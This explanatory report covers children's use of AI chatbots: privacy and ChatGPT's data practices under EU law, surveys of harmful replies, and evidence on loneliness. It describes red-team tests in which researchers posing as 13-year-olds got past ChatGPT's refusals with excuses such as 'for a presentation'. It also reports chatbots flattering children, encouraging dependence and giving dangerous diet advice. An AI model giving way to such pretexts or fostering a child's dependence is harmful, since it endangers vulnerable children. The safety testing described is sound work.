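It is less clear whether boys and girls differ. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025), citing Common Sense Media research from that year, wrote that boys use AI companions more to solve problems and girls more for emotional conversation. eSafety, which asked a larger sample about specific purposes, found that boys and girls used chatbots in much the same way.

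### Whether chatbots meet a need

One argument for chatbots as confidants is that some children would otherwise tell nobody. eSafety accepts that AI may be meeting needs for some children who aren't comfortable seeking support from people, don't want to be a burden or can't easily get professional help. A chatbot is free and available at any hour. Children also find some subjects very hard to raise with an adult. In *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*, Vilcarino (2026) reported on an American survey in which many young people had turned to chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, including sexual ones.

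Chatbots can also refer children to people who can help. In the American survey, 39% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. Common Sense Media considers this rate too low for children who are struggling. But the 61% who never got such information include children who had only mentioned an argument with a friend, for whom a helpline number would have been out of place. The survey doesn't show how many children in distress weren't told where to find support.

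One concern is the quality of the help. In 2025, researchers at Internet Matters tested three chatbots over 17 days by posing as a 12-year-old boy and a 15-year-old girl. When they asked where to turn for help with restrictive eating, ChatGPT linked to Childline, a British helpline for children. A chatbot on Character.AI began to give advice on rapid weight loss before a filter cut it off. Snapchat's My AI refused to discuss the details of weight loss but named no source of help. The test is more than a year old and used only two invented children, so it shows that replies could vary widely but not how often they were bad.

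Children may not notice bad advice. Of the British users, 40% had no concerns about following a chatbot's advice, and among vulnerable children it was 50%. A chatbot also has only what the child has typed to go on. If a boy describes a quarrel with his father, a friend who knows the family might question his version, but sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user) makes a chatbot less likely to do so.

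Another worry is that chatbots will take the place of people. In Axios' *AI companions* (2025), Pilyoung Kim, who directs the Center for Brain, AI and Child, pointed to replies in which a chatbot claims to understand a child better than a brother does. Kim thinks such replies suggest to children that a chatbot is better than a human relationship. In a milder example from Internet Matters, a Character.AI chatbot wrote, "I remember feeling so trapped at your age", as if it had once been young. Common Sense Media adds that when children take sensitive questions to AI, the adults around them lose a way of finding out what is wrong.

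Much of this disagreement depends on what the child would have done without a chatbot. A 15-year-old who would have kept quiet about an eating problem gains from even a mediocre reply that mentions a helpline, but one who would have told her mother may be worse off telling ChatGPT instead. None of the surveys asked children what they would have done otherwise. Only a small share would take their feelings to a chatbot first, which suggests that most use chatbots in addition to talking to people. But less happy children, who have the most to gain from another place to talk, are also the most likely to choose a chatbot over a person. Among the American children who rated their happiness at six out of ten or lower, 16% would go to a chatbot first, compared with 2% of the happiest.

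UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), a policy paper on children's rights and chatbots, argues that governments should act before harm occurs. It compares the approaches of six jurisdictions as of May 2026, when few had rules specific to chatbots, and comes with separate recommendations for companies. The case for prevention is strong where a reply could endanger a child. It is weaker for keeping chatbots off personal subjects altogether, because that would also shut out the Australian children who said they had no one else to talk to.

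## The personal information children give to chatbots

Children who confide in a chatbot also give information to the company that runs it. In a survey by Australia's eSafety Commissioner, 37% of the children who had used an AI assistant or companion, or about 29% of all the children surveyed, said they had shared something personal, private or sensitive with one. Some may only have typed a name or birth date to open an account. If children's names, birth dates and parents' names are not counted, the figure is 32% of users, or about a quarter of all the children surveyed.

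Companies differ in what they do with the information children give their chatbots. In the EU, OpenAI keeps a teenager's ChatGPT conversations until the teenager deletes them, and by default it may train its models on them. It doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s.

### What children share

Users had most often shared photos of themselves or their friends (20% of users), followed by secrets they hadn't told anyone else (12%), their birthday (12%), their full name (11%) and their school or workplace (11%). Five per cent had given their address.

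Children probably uploaded many of the photos to edit them rather than to confide in a chatbot. About half of users had edited an image with these tools, and 20% had altered someone's appearance, which usually requires uploading a picture. Photos are still risky because they can identify a child, and the friends in them may never have agreed to the upload.

eSafety doesn't count hobbies, likes and dislikes or wish lists as personal information. Between 22% and 34% of users had shared each of these. They are harmless enough in themselves, but a wish list is worth more to an advertiser than most secrets are.

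Younger children were about as likely as teenagers to have shared personal information, but there was a large difference by sexuality. Among teenagers who used chatbots, 57% of sexually diverse ones had shared personal information, compared with 35% of straight ones. Part of this gap exists because telling a chatbot your sexuality counts as sharing, and straight teenagers have less reason to mention it (5% had, compared with 26% of sexually diverse teenagers). That can't explain why 29% of sexually diverse teenagers had shared secrets, compared with 10% of straight ones. The sexually diverse group is small, but a threefold difference is unlikely to be chance.

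The American figures are less detailed. In Robb and Mann's 2025 survey, about a quarter of the teenagers who had used AI companions had shared personal or private information with them. That is roughly 17% of all the teenagers surveyed, though the survey defined companions broadly.

Most American children have some idea that a company may reuse what they type to a chatbot. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 71% correctly said that chatbots might use what people tell them to train or improve the AI. But only 24% chose "definitely true". The other 46% chose "probably true", and some must have been guessing. Children who know that this happens also don't necessarily know how to stop it.

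### Whether emotional talk lowers caution

eSafety suggests that emotional conversations may make children less careful with their information. It takes the idea from a 2025 report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions. A chatbot that responds warmly and validates what its users tell it may come to feel trustworthy, and people who trust a listener may pay less attention to what they are giving away.

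eSafety did not test this, and its figures point both ways. Sexually diverse teenagers, who confide in chatbots more than their straight peers, also share more personal information with them. Children with a disability or diagnosis talk about their feelings more than other children too (28% of users, against 20%), yet they were about equally likely to have shared personal information. If emotional talk made children less careful in general, you would expect a difference there as well.

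Much of the sharing has simpler explanations than a chatbot's warmth. A girl who wants advice about a quarrel has to describe it, and she might give the same details to a chatbot with no warmth. Other children may open up because they feel that nobody is there to judge them.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning children to a warm or a plain chatbot and comparing what the children reveal. The idea is plausible enough to justify warning children, but eSafety's survey is weak evidence for it.

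### One message through ChatGPT

Suppose a 15-year-old boy in Cologne has a free ChatGPT account and gave his real date of birth. He writes that he is gay and has told nobody, and uploads a photo of himself with a boy from his class.

He may see a reminder before the photo uploads. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced warnings against sharing private or sensitive images. They are part of a version of ChatGPT that the company switches on automatically for accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* adds that the reminder appears only before some uploads. OpenAI describes the reminder only for images, but the more sensitive part of his message is the text.

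**Storage.** ChatGPT saves the conversation to his account until he deletes it. Archiving it doesn't change how long it is kept, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI Ireland is legally responsible for his data, but the servers are outside the EU, in the United States and elsewhere.

Parents can't read their child's conversations with ChatGPT, even if they have linked their accounts. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to open chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, give technical support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It advises people not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used", which is sensible but doesn't much help a child who opened ChatGPT to share a secret.

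If memory is on, ChatGPT may also save the fact that he is gay as a separate note. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can then use the note in later replies or to word a web search. One of those replies could mention that he is gay while his sister is looking at the screen. Where memory is available, it is on by default for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, except in some regions. OpenAI does not name those regions, so it is unclear whether they include the EU.

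OpenAI may use a child's conversations with ChatGPT to train its models unless the child has turned off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, this setting is under Settings > Data controls and is on by default for personal accounts. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to turn it off separately in each browser.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that opting out of training covers only new conversations, so it does not protect messages a child has already sent. If the child later gives any reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on that whole conversation despite the opt-out. The company says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but this is not a promise to remove all of it.

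Linking a child's account to a parent's makes it harder for the child to opt out of training. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists training among the settings that only the parent can change while the accounts are linked, and it is on by default. A mother who links the accounts to protect her son therefore also stops him from opting out himself, probably without meaning to. He would have to ask her to turn training off or unlink the accounts himself, and ChatGPT notifies her if he unlinks them.

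The easier option is a temporary chat, which the user has to choose before writing. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats or create memories from them, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

**Deletion.** A child who regrets sending ChatGPT a message may have three things to delete: the chat, the memory made from it, and a photo saved separately in the child's file library. Deleting the chat doesn't necessarily remove the other two. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from the child's account at once and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, but it can keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons. Deletion also doesn't remove material that OpenAI has already separated from the child's identity, which can happen when a user allows training.

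OpenAI brought advertising to ChatGPT in Europe a week before the Commission's decision. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark* gives the starting date as 24 August. The expansion covers 31 countries and only the Free plan and Go, the cheapest subscription, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

The boy in Cologne should see no ads. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company doesn't show them to accounts it identifies as under 18, either from the age the user gave or from its own estimate. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* says ads are "not currently shown to teens in any tier", which leaves the company free to change this practice.

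Some children can still see ads. A child who gave a false birth date, and whom OpenAI also estimates to be an adult, would get the adult version, which can show ads. A child who isn't signed in might also see ads, although OpenAI limits these to ads suitable for all ages.

OpenAI did not at first personalise ads in the EU, meaning that it did not use past chats or memories to choose them. It can still use the current conversation, location and time of day. It keeps ads away from sensitive topics, including health, mental health and politics, and gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks. A child whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult could therefore see an ad for trainers after asking about them, but the advertiser wouldn't learn who had asked.

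Apart from advertising, being under 18 changes little about how OpenAI handles what a user writes. The protections in ChatGPT for Teens mostly concern what the chatbot may say to teenagers. Children under 13 aren't supposed to use ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it doesn't knowingly collect their data and will investigate if someone reports a younger user. That leaves a gap, since almost two-thirds of the Australian children aged 10 to 12 had used an AI assistant.

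### What EU data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires a company to have a legal ground for each use of personal data. These grounds include consent, carrying out a contract, and the company's "legitimate interests", provided the interests of the person whose data is used don't outweigh them.

Article 8 of the GDPR lets children consent for themselves to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16. Countries may lower that age, but not below 13. Germany and Ireland have kept 16, while France chose 15, Italy 14 and Belgium 13. For a child under the national age limit, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that this has happened.

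These ages matter only where a company relies on consent to use personal data, and they are not minimum ages for using a chatbot. OpenAI mostly relies on other legal grounds. It treats answering a prompt as part of its contract with the user, and training as a legitimate interest. It does ask for consent to personalise ads, which under-18s aren't meant to see. The boy's data is therefore treated almost the same whether he lives in Cologne, where he is too young to consent, or in Lyon, where he is old enough.

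OpenAI requires everyone under 18 to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT. But linking a teenager's account to a parent's is optional, so a teenager can use ChatGPT without a parent confirming that permission to the company.

Other parts of the GDPR may protect a 15-year-old more than Article 8 does. A company that relies on legitimate interests must weigh them against the user's, with particular care if the user is a child. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can justify training an AI model, but only after weighing the particular case. Training on a 15-year-old's chats unless he finds the setting to turn it off seems harder to defend than doing the same with an adult's.

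The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, which companies may use only under additional conditions, such as explicit consent. In its table of legal grounds, OpenAI puts everything people type under "User Content", so a boy's message about his sexuality is in the same category as a question about his maths homework. The table doesn't show how the stricter rules apply to free text, which is a difficult question because users can write anything.

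He also has the right to ask for a copy of his data, have it deleted and object to its use for training. The GDPR requires companies to explain all this in language a child can understand. OpenAI spreads the explanation over a long privacy policy and at least half a dozen help pages. Few 15-year-olds would have the patience to read through these and work out that they may have three things to delete.

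In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT had no age check. The service was unavailable in Italy for about a month. In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, finding that it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing an adequate legal basis and had failed to check users' ages. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

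The Garante also acted against the companion app Replika, fining its American developer, Luka, €5 million in 2025. Luka had said minors were not allowed to use Replika, but the Garante found that the company had no mechanism for checking users' ages.

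## Harmful replies and interactions that children report

In Australia, 20% of the children who had used an AI assistant or companion, or about 16% of all the children surveyed, reported at least one interaction that the eSafety Commissioner counts as potentially inappropriate or harmful. In the United States, 17% of the children who had used a chatbot told Common Sense Media that the chatbot had produced something they felt wasn't OK for someone their age.

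Neither figure is a rate for ChatGPT. The evidence on ChatGPT comes mainly from campaign groups. In 2025 and 2026, their researchers posed as 13-year-olds, asked it for dangerous material and often got it. These tests don't measure how many children make such requests.

### What makes up the 20%

eSafety gave children a list of things a chatbot might have done and asked whether any of them had ever happened.

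| Category | What the question asked about | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling behaviour | Trying to make the child keep talking (8%), suggesting that it is the only "person" who really understands them (5%), suggesting they wouldn't be okay without it (4%), bossing them around (4%), claiming to be jealous of friends or family (3%) | 13% |
| Hateful statements | "Mean, offensive or unfair things" about a group, such as girls or women (5%) or people from a particular country or culture (4%) | 9% |
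| Harmful advice | Suggesting it's okay to do something that might hurt or upset someone else (4%), or that might hurt the child or be bad for their body (4%) | 6% |
| Bullying | Mean remarks or name-calling (4%), offensive remarks about the child's own identity (3%) | 6% |
| Sexual content or nude images | Sending a nude image or video (4%), chatting about kissing or sex (4%), sending a sexual image or video (3%) | 7% of teenage users |

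The first four categories add up to 34%, so some children reported several kinds.

The most common item, at 8%, is also one of the mildest. eSafety's text describes it as a chatbot trying to keep children talking when they wanted to stop, but its chart doesn't mention that they wanted to stop. Chatbots routinely end a reply by offering to do something more, and a child could count such an offer. Most evidently didn't, since the figure would otherwise be far higher.

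The 20% therefore combines very different experiences. It could include a boy whose chatbot kept suggesting another quiz and a girl who got a reply approving of her plan to stop eating lunch. The hateful statements might include a racist speech a child asked for while writing a history essay. Six percent of users, or just under 5% of all the children surveyed, reported harmful advice, which is probably the experience closest to what parents fear.

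Younger children were about as likely as teenagers to report one of these interactions, and children with a disability were about as likely as those without. Sexually diverse teenagers were again the exception. Among those who used chatbots, 31% reported at least one such interaction, compared with 16% of straight teenagers, and 23% reported controlling behaviour, compared with 11%. They also use AI companions more and flirt more with chatbots, which may explain part of the gap. These figures are less certain because the group is small.

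### Whom children tell

Common Sense Media asked only whether a chatbot had ever produced something that the child considered wrong or unsuitable for their age. Eight per cent of chatbot users said this had happened more than once, 9% said it had happened once, and 6% preferred not to answer. The 17% who said it had happened at least once make up about 12% of all the American children surveyed.

The 17% and 20% figures measure different things and could easily have been far apart. The American children judged for themselves what was wrong, whereas eSafety's researchers drew up the list used in Australia. A boy who enjoys being told that his chatbot is the only one who understands him would count in Australia but probably not in the United States. If a gruesome picture frightened him, that would count in the United States but might not match anything on the Australian list.

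Common Sense Media then asked those who had seen something whether they told a trusted adult the last time it happened. A third (33%) had, 53% had not, and 14% declined to say. Only about 140 children answered, so the 33% could be off by eight points or more. Some of the 53% may have thought the matter too trivial to mention. Still, most children who see a bad reply probably don't tell their parents.

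Of the 717 Australian children who had ever felt something negative because of a chatbot, 63% had talked to a real person about it at least some of the time, but only 6% had done so every time. Teenagers were less likely to have told anyone than children aged 10 to 12 (59% against 73%). The 63% figure is weak evidence that the Australian children are more forthcoming, because a "real person" includes friends and the most common negative feeling was confusion, which is easier to bring up than a sexual image.

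### What the answers can't show

eSafety asked about assistants and companions together, so its figures don't show which product was responsible. They do rule out the idea that companion apps account for nearly all the trouble. About 308 children reported a potentially harmful interaction, and only about 156 had ever used a companion. Even if all 156 were among the 308, that would leave some 150 children who had used only assistants, or about 11% of the children in that position. If none of them were, the share would be 22%. The true figure for children who use only assistants is somewhere between the two, and it covers Gemini, Grok and the rest as well as ChatGPT.

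The survey also doesn't show whether a child had asked for the content. eSafety acknowledges this about the nude images and sexual chats, and adds that some teenagers may be using chatbots to explore their sexuality, which is a normal part of growing up. If a chatbot answers a 16-year-old's request for sexual content too freely, it needs better refusals. Turning a conversation about homework towards sex is a much more serious fault.

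The two surveys also don't report how serious the content was or whether any child acted on harmful advice. "Ever" can mean a single odd remark two years ago or daily abuse, though Common Sense Media did separate one occasion from several.

Children also can't report harm they don't recognise. A girl who wants to lose weight may think a chatbot's dangerously strict diet is good advice. So the 6% figure for harmful advice could well be too low, even if the 13% for controlling behaviour is too high.

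### Reporting a reply to the company

Children can tell a company about bad replies only if they know how to report them. eSafety asked children how many of the tools they had used offered a way to do this. Just over half of users (52%) weren't sure, 16% thought none did, and 32% knew of a reporting option in at least some of their tools. Among children who had experienced a potentially harmful interaction, 50% knew of one.

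These answers measure what children know about the tools, which may differ from what the tools offer. OpenAI, for example, has a web reporting form for people in the EU. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested this form in September 2025. Its researchers opened an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. They then reported the 20 most harmful replies one by one.

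OpenAI answered one report within two weeks. Its message didn't identify which report it was about or offer any next step. The company may have acted on the other reports without writing back, and the reports came from one account on one day. But a real 13-year-old who had filled in the form would have had little reason to do it again.

### Researchers posing as 13-year-olds

The best-known test of ChatGPT is *Fake Friend*, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published in August 2025. CCDH invented three American 13-year-olds: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight and a boy interested in drink and drugs. It wrote 20 prompts for each. Researchers spent up to two hours per child entering the prompts into ChatGPT. When ChatGPT refused, they tried again with an excuse such as "for a presentation" or "for a friend". Two of the three accounts received a harmful reply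 within two minutes of registering, and the third received one within 20 minutes.

CCDH also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, the interface that programmers use to reach the model. Researchers read all 1,200 replies and labelled as harmful those that could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 638 replies harmful, which is the widely quoted 53%.

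That percentage depends heavily on the choice of prompts. All 638 harmful replies came from 36 of the 60 prompts. About 89% of the 720 replies to those 36 prompts were harmful, while the other 24 prompts never produced a harmful reply in 20 attempts. A different list of prompts could therefore have given 20% or 80%.

The 53% also isn't a rate for children's accounts, because API requests don't include an account's age and only one of the 60 prompts mentioned a 13-year-old. The test in the app is closer to a child's experience, and there 45 of the 60 prompts (75%) led to a harmful reply. CCDH suspects that hidden instructions in the app make the model more compliant. The excuses and the earlier conversation may have contributed too.

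The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges. Its report, published by PBS as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning but then supplied detailed, personalised plans. After seeing the study, OpenAI said its work on refining the chatbot was ongoing.

The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5, which took a new approach to sensitive prompts. CCDH sent 120 prompts to GPT-5 and to the older GPT-4o, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. Kaun (2026), who presented CCDH's work at the EU event in May, reports in the slides that 53% of GPT-5's replies were harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. The slides also give 43% for *Fake Friend*, which looks like a mistake. The gap between the models is about 12 replies out of 120 and could be due to chance.

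GPT-5 suggested a way to continue the conversation 99% of the time, compared with 9% for the older model. Such a suggestion is worrying in a conversation about self-harm, because it gives a child the next question to ask. But a follow-up isn't harmful in itself. In the Dublin test, one reply about a starvation diet ended with an offer to write a safer diet.

In March 2026, CCDH and CNN extended the method to ten chatbots and to requests for help with violent attacks. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported that the testers used accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and collected more than 700 replies. Eight of the ten chatbots helped, Perplexity and Meta AI in nearly every test. Claude, made by Anthropic, did best, and Kaun treats its refusals as proof that effective safeguards are technically possible.

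All these researchers set out to find failures, which is a sensible way to test a safeguard. But it means the 53% figure does not measure the chance that a child's conversation with ChatGPT goes wrong.

Explicit requests may also be easier to handle safely than problems a child doesn't name. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people. A child with an unnamed problem could get a pleasant but useless reply, which a count of dangerous instructions would not include.

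### The tests of late 2026

The 2025 tests predate most of the protections that OpenAI now advertises, including ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute finished a round of tests shortly before the launch and repeated the same prompts afterwards on the same kinds of accounts. Comparing the two rounds can show what the new version changed, which a single round could not.

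The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, based on more than 4,000 prompts, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. It also scored below the Institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five most severe kinds of harm. Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play, but others got worse in the new version.

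The Institute also tested the alerts that OpenAI says it sends to a linked parent when a teenager may be in danger. Testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert came. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations, and Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports only two in total. OpenAI promises alerts only in "limited high-risk situations", so not every prompt should have triggered one. But the lack of any alert for the new accounts is much harder to defend, because a child in crisis may come to harm before several weeks have passed.

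OpenAI disputed the findings and defended how it links accounts, according to Tech Times UK. The Institute has competing interests because it belongs to an organisation that campaigns for tighter rules on children's technology, and it takes money from industry, including some of the companies whose products it rates. It states that funders have no say over its results.

CCDH published its own repeat, *Safety Not Found*, in November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) gives the main results, though it gets the group's name slightly wrong. ChatGPT gave simulated children harmful replies in 41% of cases, and in 82% once researchers used simple ways around its refusals. It almost never notified the parents of a child who appeared to be in crisis.

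The fall from 53% to 41% may mean that ChatGPT has become somewhat safer, but the earlier study shows that such figures depend heavily on the prompts, which the news summary doesn't list. The jump to 82% is more informative because both results come from the same study. If a child can get past a refusal with a simple excuse, the refusal may stop one who asks on impulse, but it won't stop a determined child, who is likely to be in more danger.

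Two organisations using different methods have found serious failures in the current ChatGPT within two months of each other. Both are campaigners, so their exact percentages should be treated with caution, but the conclusion that the safeguards are unreliable does not depend on those figures.

### What four companion services told the regulator

A regulator can also require companies to describe their safeguards. On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices requiring four companion services, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, to explain what they had done to protect children between July and September. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises the answers and warns that receiving a notice doesn't mean a service is worse than others.

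Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi all lacked a robust way of checking users' ages. Only Character.AI directed users to sources of help when their messages mentioned self-harm. Chub AI and Nomi had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, although Nomi had only seven employees in all. Chai had the equivalent of six or seven full-time staff in those roles, and Character.AI had 37. Chub AI and Nomi also weren't checking both users' messages and the chatbot's output on every model they should have covered.

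The companies also gave the number of user reports that they had confirmed as breaches of their rules. Worldwide, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography and 642 about self-harm in the three months, while Nomi confirmed none about pornography and two about self-harm. These totals are of little help in judging which service is safer, because a service can confirm only the reports it receives and examines. Character.AI has far more users and more people to read reports than Nomi, which has no safety staff.

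Few Australian children use the services that had the weakest safeguards. In the survey, about 0.4% had ever used Chub AI (roughly eight children) and 0.3% had ever used Nomi (roughly six).

All four have since made changes, according to eSafety. Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s there. Chub AI withdrew from the country, Chai now requires a paid subscription to chat, and Nomi promised further age checks. Australia's new codes on age-restricted material took effect in March 2026, just after the children's survey ended, so the survey's 20% figure predates them.

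## Whether chatbot use harms children's wellbeing

Researchers have not established whether chatbots make children in general lonelier or less happy. American children who use AI every day feel lonely more often than those who rarely or never use it. But the limited evidence on whether distress or AI use comes first among adolescents suggests that distress leads to reliance on AI, rather than the reverse. In the most informative experiment, which did not involve children, giving up AI assistants for two weeks made ChatGPT users very slightly less lonely.

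Children's reports of bad chatbot replies show what children encounter but not how it affects them, so they can't establish whether chatbot use harms their wellbeing. A child may laugh at a rude reply and forget it. Surveys of harmful content would also miss a child who sees less of her friends after months of polite replies.

### Lonelier children use AI more

Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed American children aged 9 to 17 and compared frequent and infrequent users of AI. The loneliness figures in the table cover all the children surveyed, and the last column covers only those who use AI.

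| How often the child uses AI | Feels lonely at least some of the time | Would find a month without AI hard |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 54% | 42% |
| Weekly | 47% | 18% |
| Monthly | 44% | 6% |
| Less than once a month | 33% (includes children who never use AI) | 5% |

The top and bottom groups each contain roughly 300 children, so a gap of 21 points is too wide to be due to chance. But "at least some of the time" includes children who feel lonely only occasionally, and the difference in happiness was modest. On a scale from 0 to 10, daily users rated their lives 7.9 on average, and children who never use AI rated theirs 8.5.

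One explanation is that lonely children turn to chatbots for company or advice. Of the children who often feel lonely, 14% would tell a chatbot about their feelings before telling any person, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never feel lonely. Another explanation is that time spent with AI replaces time spent with people.

Or something else may cause both AI use and loneliness. Age is one candidate, because 29% of teenagers use AI daily, compared with 17% of children aged 9 to 12. If teenagers are also lonelier, the gap would appear even if AI had no effect. Trouble at school could also explain it, because children who struggle to stay focused on their assignments are more likely to use AI for schoolwork every week (56%, against 45% of other children), and struggling at school may well be lonely. The percentages in the table don't adjust for age or trouble at school.

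About half of the loneliness gap appears between children who rarely or never use AI and those who use it monthly. A few sessions a month can't take much time away from friends, so displacement is unlikely to explain that half. But the groups are too small to rely much on the difference between any two adjacent levels of use.

A much larger study has the same problem. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion, and these users reported more loneliness than the rest (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Gallup's researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness had led young people to AI or AI had affected their social lives. In addition, most of the age range is adult.

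Gallup's other findings make it hard to blame AI for most of the loneliness. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, and those who did felt lonely less often. Young people with some online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. Those who lacked close friendships of any kind stood out for having no trusted adult outside the family, which has little to do with technology.

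Larger surveys give more precise estimates but don't show what causes what. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily users of AI had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. If 10% of the comparison group were depressed, about 13% of daily users would be. The link was stronger among younger adults, but the survey didn't include children.

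### Which comes first

Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people several times. If lonely children turn to AI, loneliness in January should predict heavier use in June, even among children who used AI equally in January. If AI takes the place of human company, heavy use in January should predict more loneliness in June.

There is very little evidence of this kind on adolescents. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, found that most studies had questioned people only once. They describe one study that followed Chinese adolescents over time, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health afterwards. The anxious and depressed teenagers wanted AI for escape and social connection, which helped explain why they came to depend on it.

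That supports the first explanation, at least for the period the study covered. It is one study in one country, and it measured dependence, which is narrower than use. Still, it is the closest available evidence on the question parents ask, and it doesn't support the idea that AI makes teenagers depressed.

The results for older groups are less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using the chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing, and less contact with other people accounted for part of the link, as would be expected if chatbot use displaces time with others. But almost two-thirds of the original group dropped out, and those who remained may have been unusually attached to the app or unhappy.

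*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reported that chatbots hadn't made people less lonely, under a headline stating that talking to one "will just make you lonelier". A finding that chatbots don't reduce loneliness doesn't show that they increase it, and an observational study can't prove that they do.

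Both effects may also operate at once. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt supported by a chatbot were less lonely in the next survey, but they also became more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. The result is fragile because a stricter analysis, meant to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, failed to produce an answer.

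### What happens when people stop

Random assignment avoids most of these difficulties. If a coin toss decides who gives up AI, the two groups should start out equally lonely, equally troubled at school and so on. Any later difference between them is then probably due to AI.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. One group gave up AI for two weeks and the other for a single day, while software blocked more than thirty AI assistants.

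The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 of the 625 participants answered that last survey. Mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly at any point.

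Very few of these people used ChatGPT as a friend. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up about 3% of the topics in their conversations. Some of those who gave up AI wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have typed. So AI may reduce people's contact with others just by answering questions that used to give them a reason to talk to someone.

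If that holds for children, homework help matters more than heart-to-heart conversations. In Common Sense Media's survey, 23% of all children, and 38% of those aged 16 and 17, would ask a chatbot for help with schoolwork before any person. A boy who no longer rings a classmate about maths homework also misses whatever else they would have talked about. But school brings children together every day whether or not they use AI, so the effect on them could be smaller than on adults who work alone.

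Even this small effect warrants caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have agreed to give up AI may make a point of seeing friends. Zhao and colleagues gave the comparison group its one day without AI partly to limit this problem. The experiment also left out the most dependent users, since anyone unwilling to go two weeks without AI for $80 would not have taken part. Loneliness fell more among participants who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but their daily minutes of use made no difference.

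*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial of the opposite change, in which researchers asked 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The researchers found no overall effect of the chats on loneliness or on relationships with other people. A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But a trial of 183 people can reliably detect only effects several times larger than the one Zhao and colleagues found, so the two results don't conflict.

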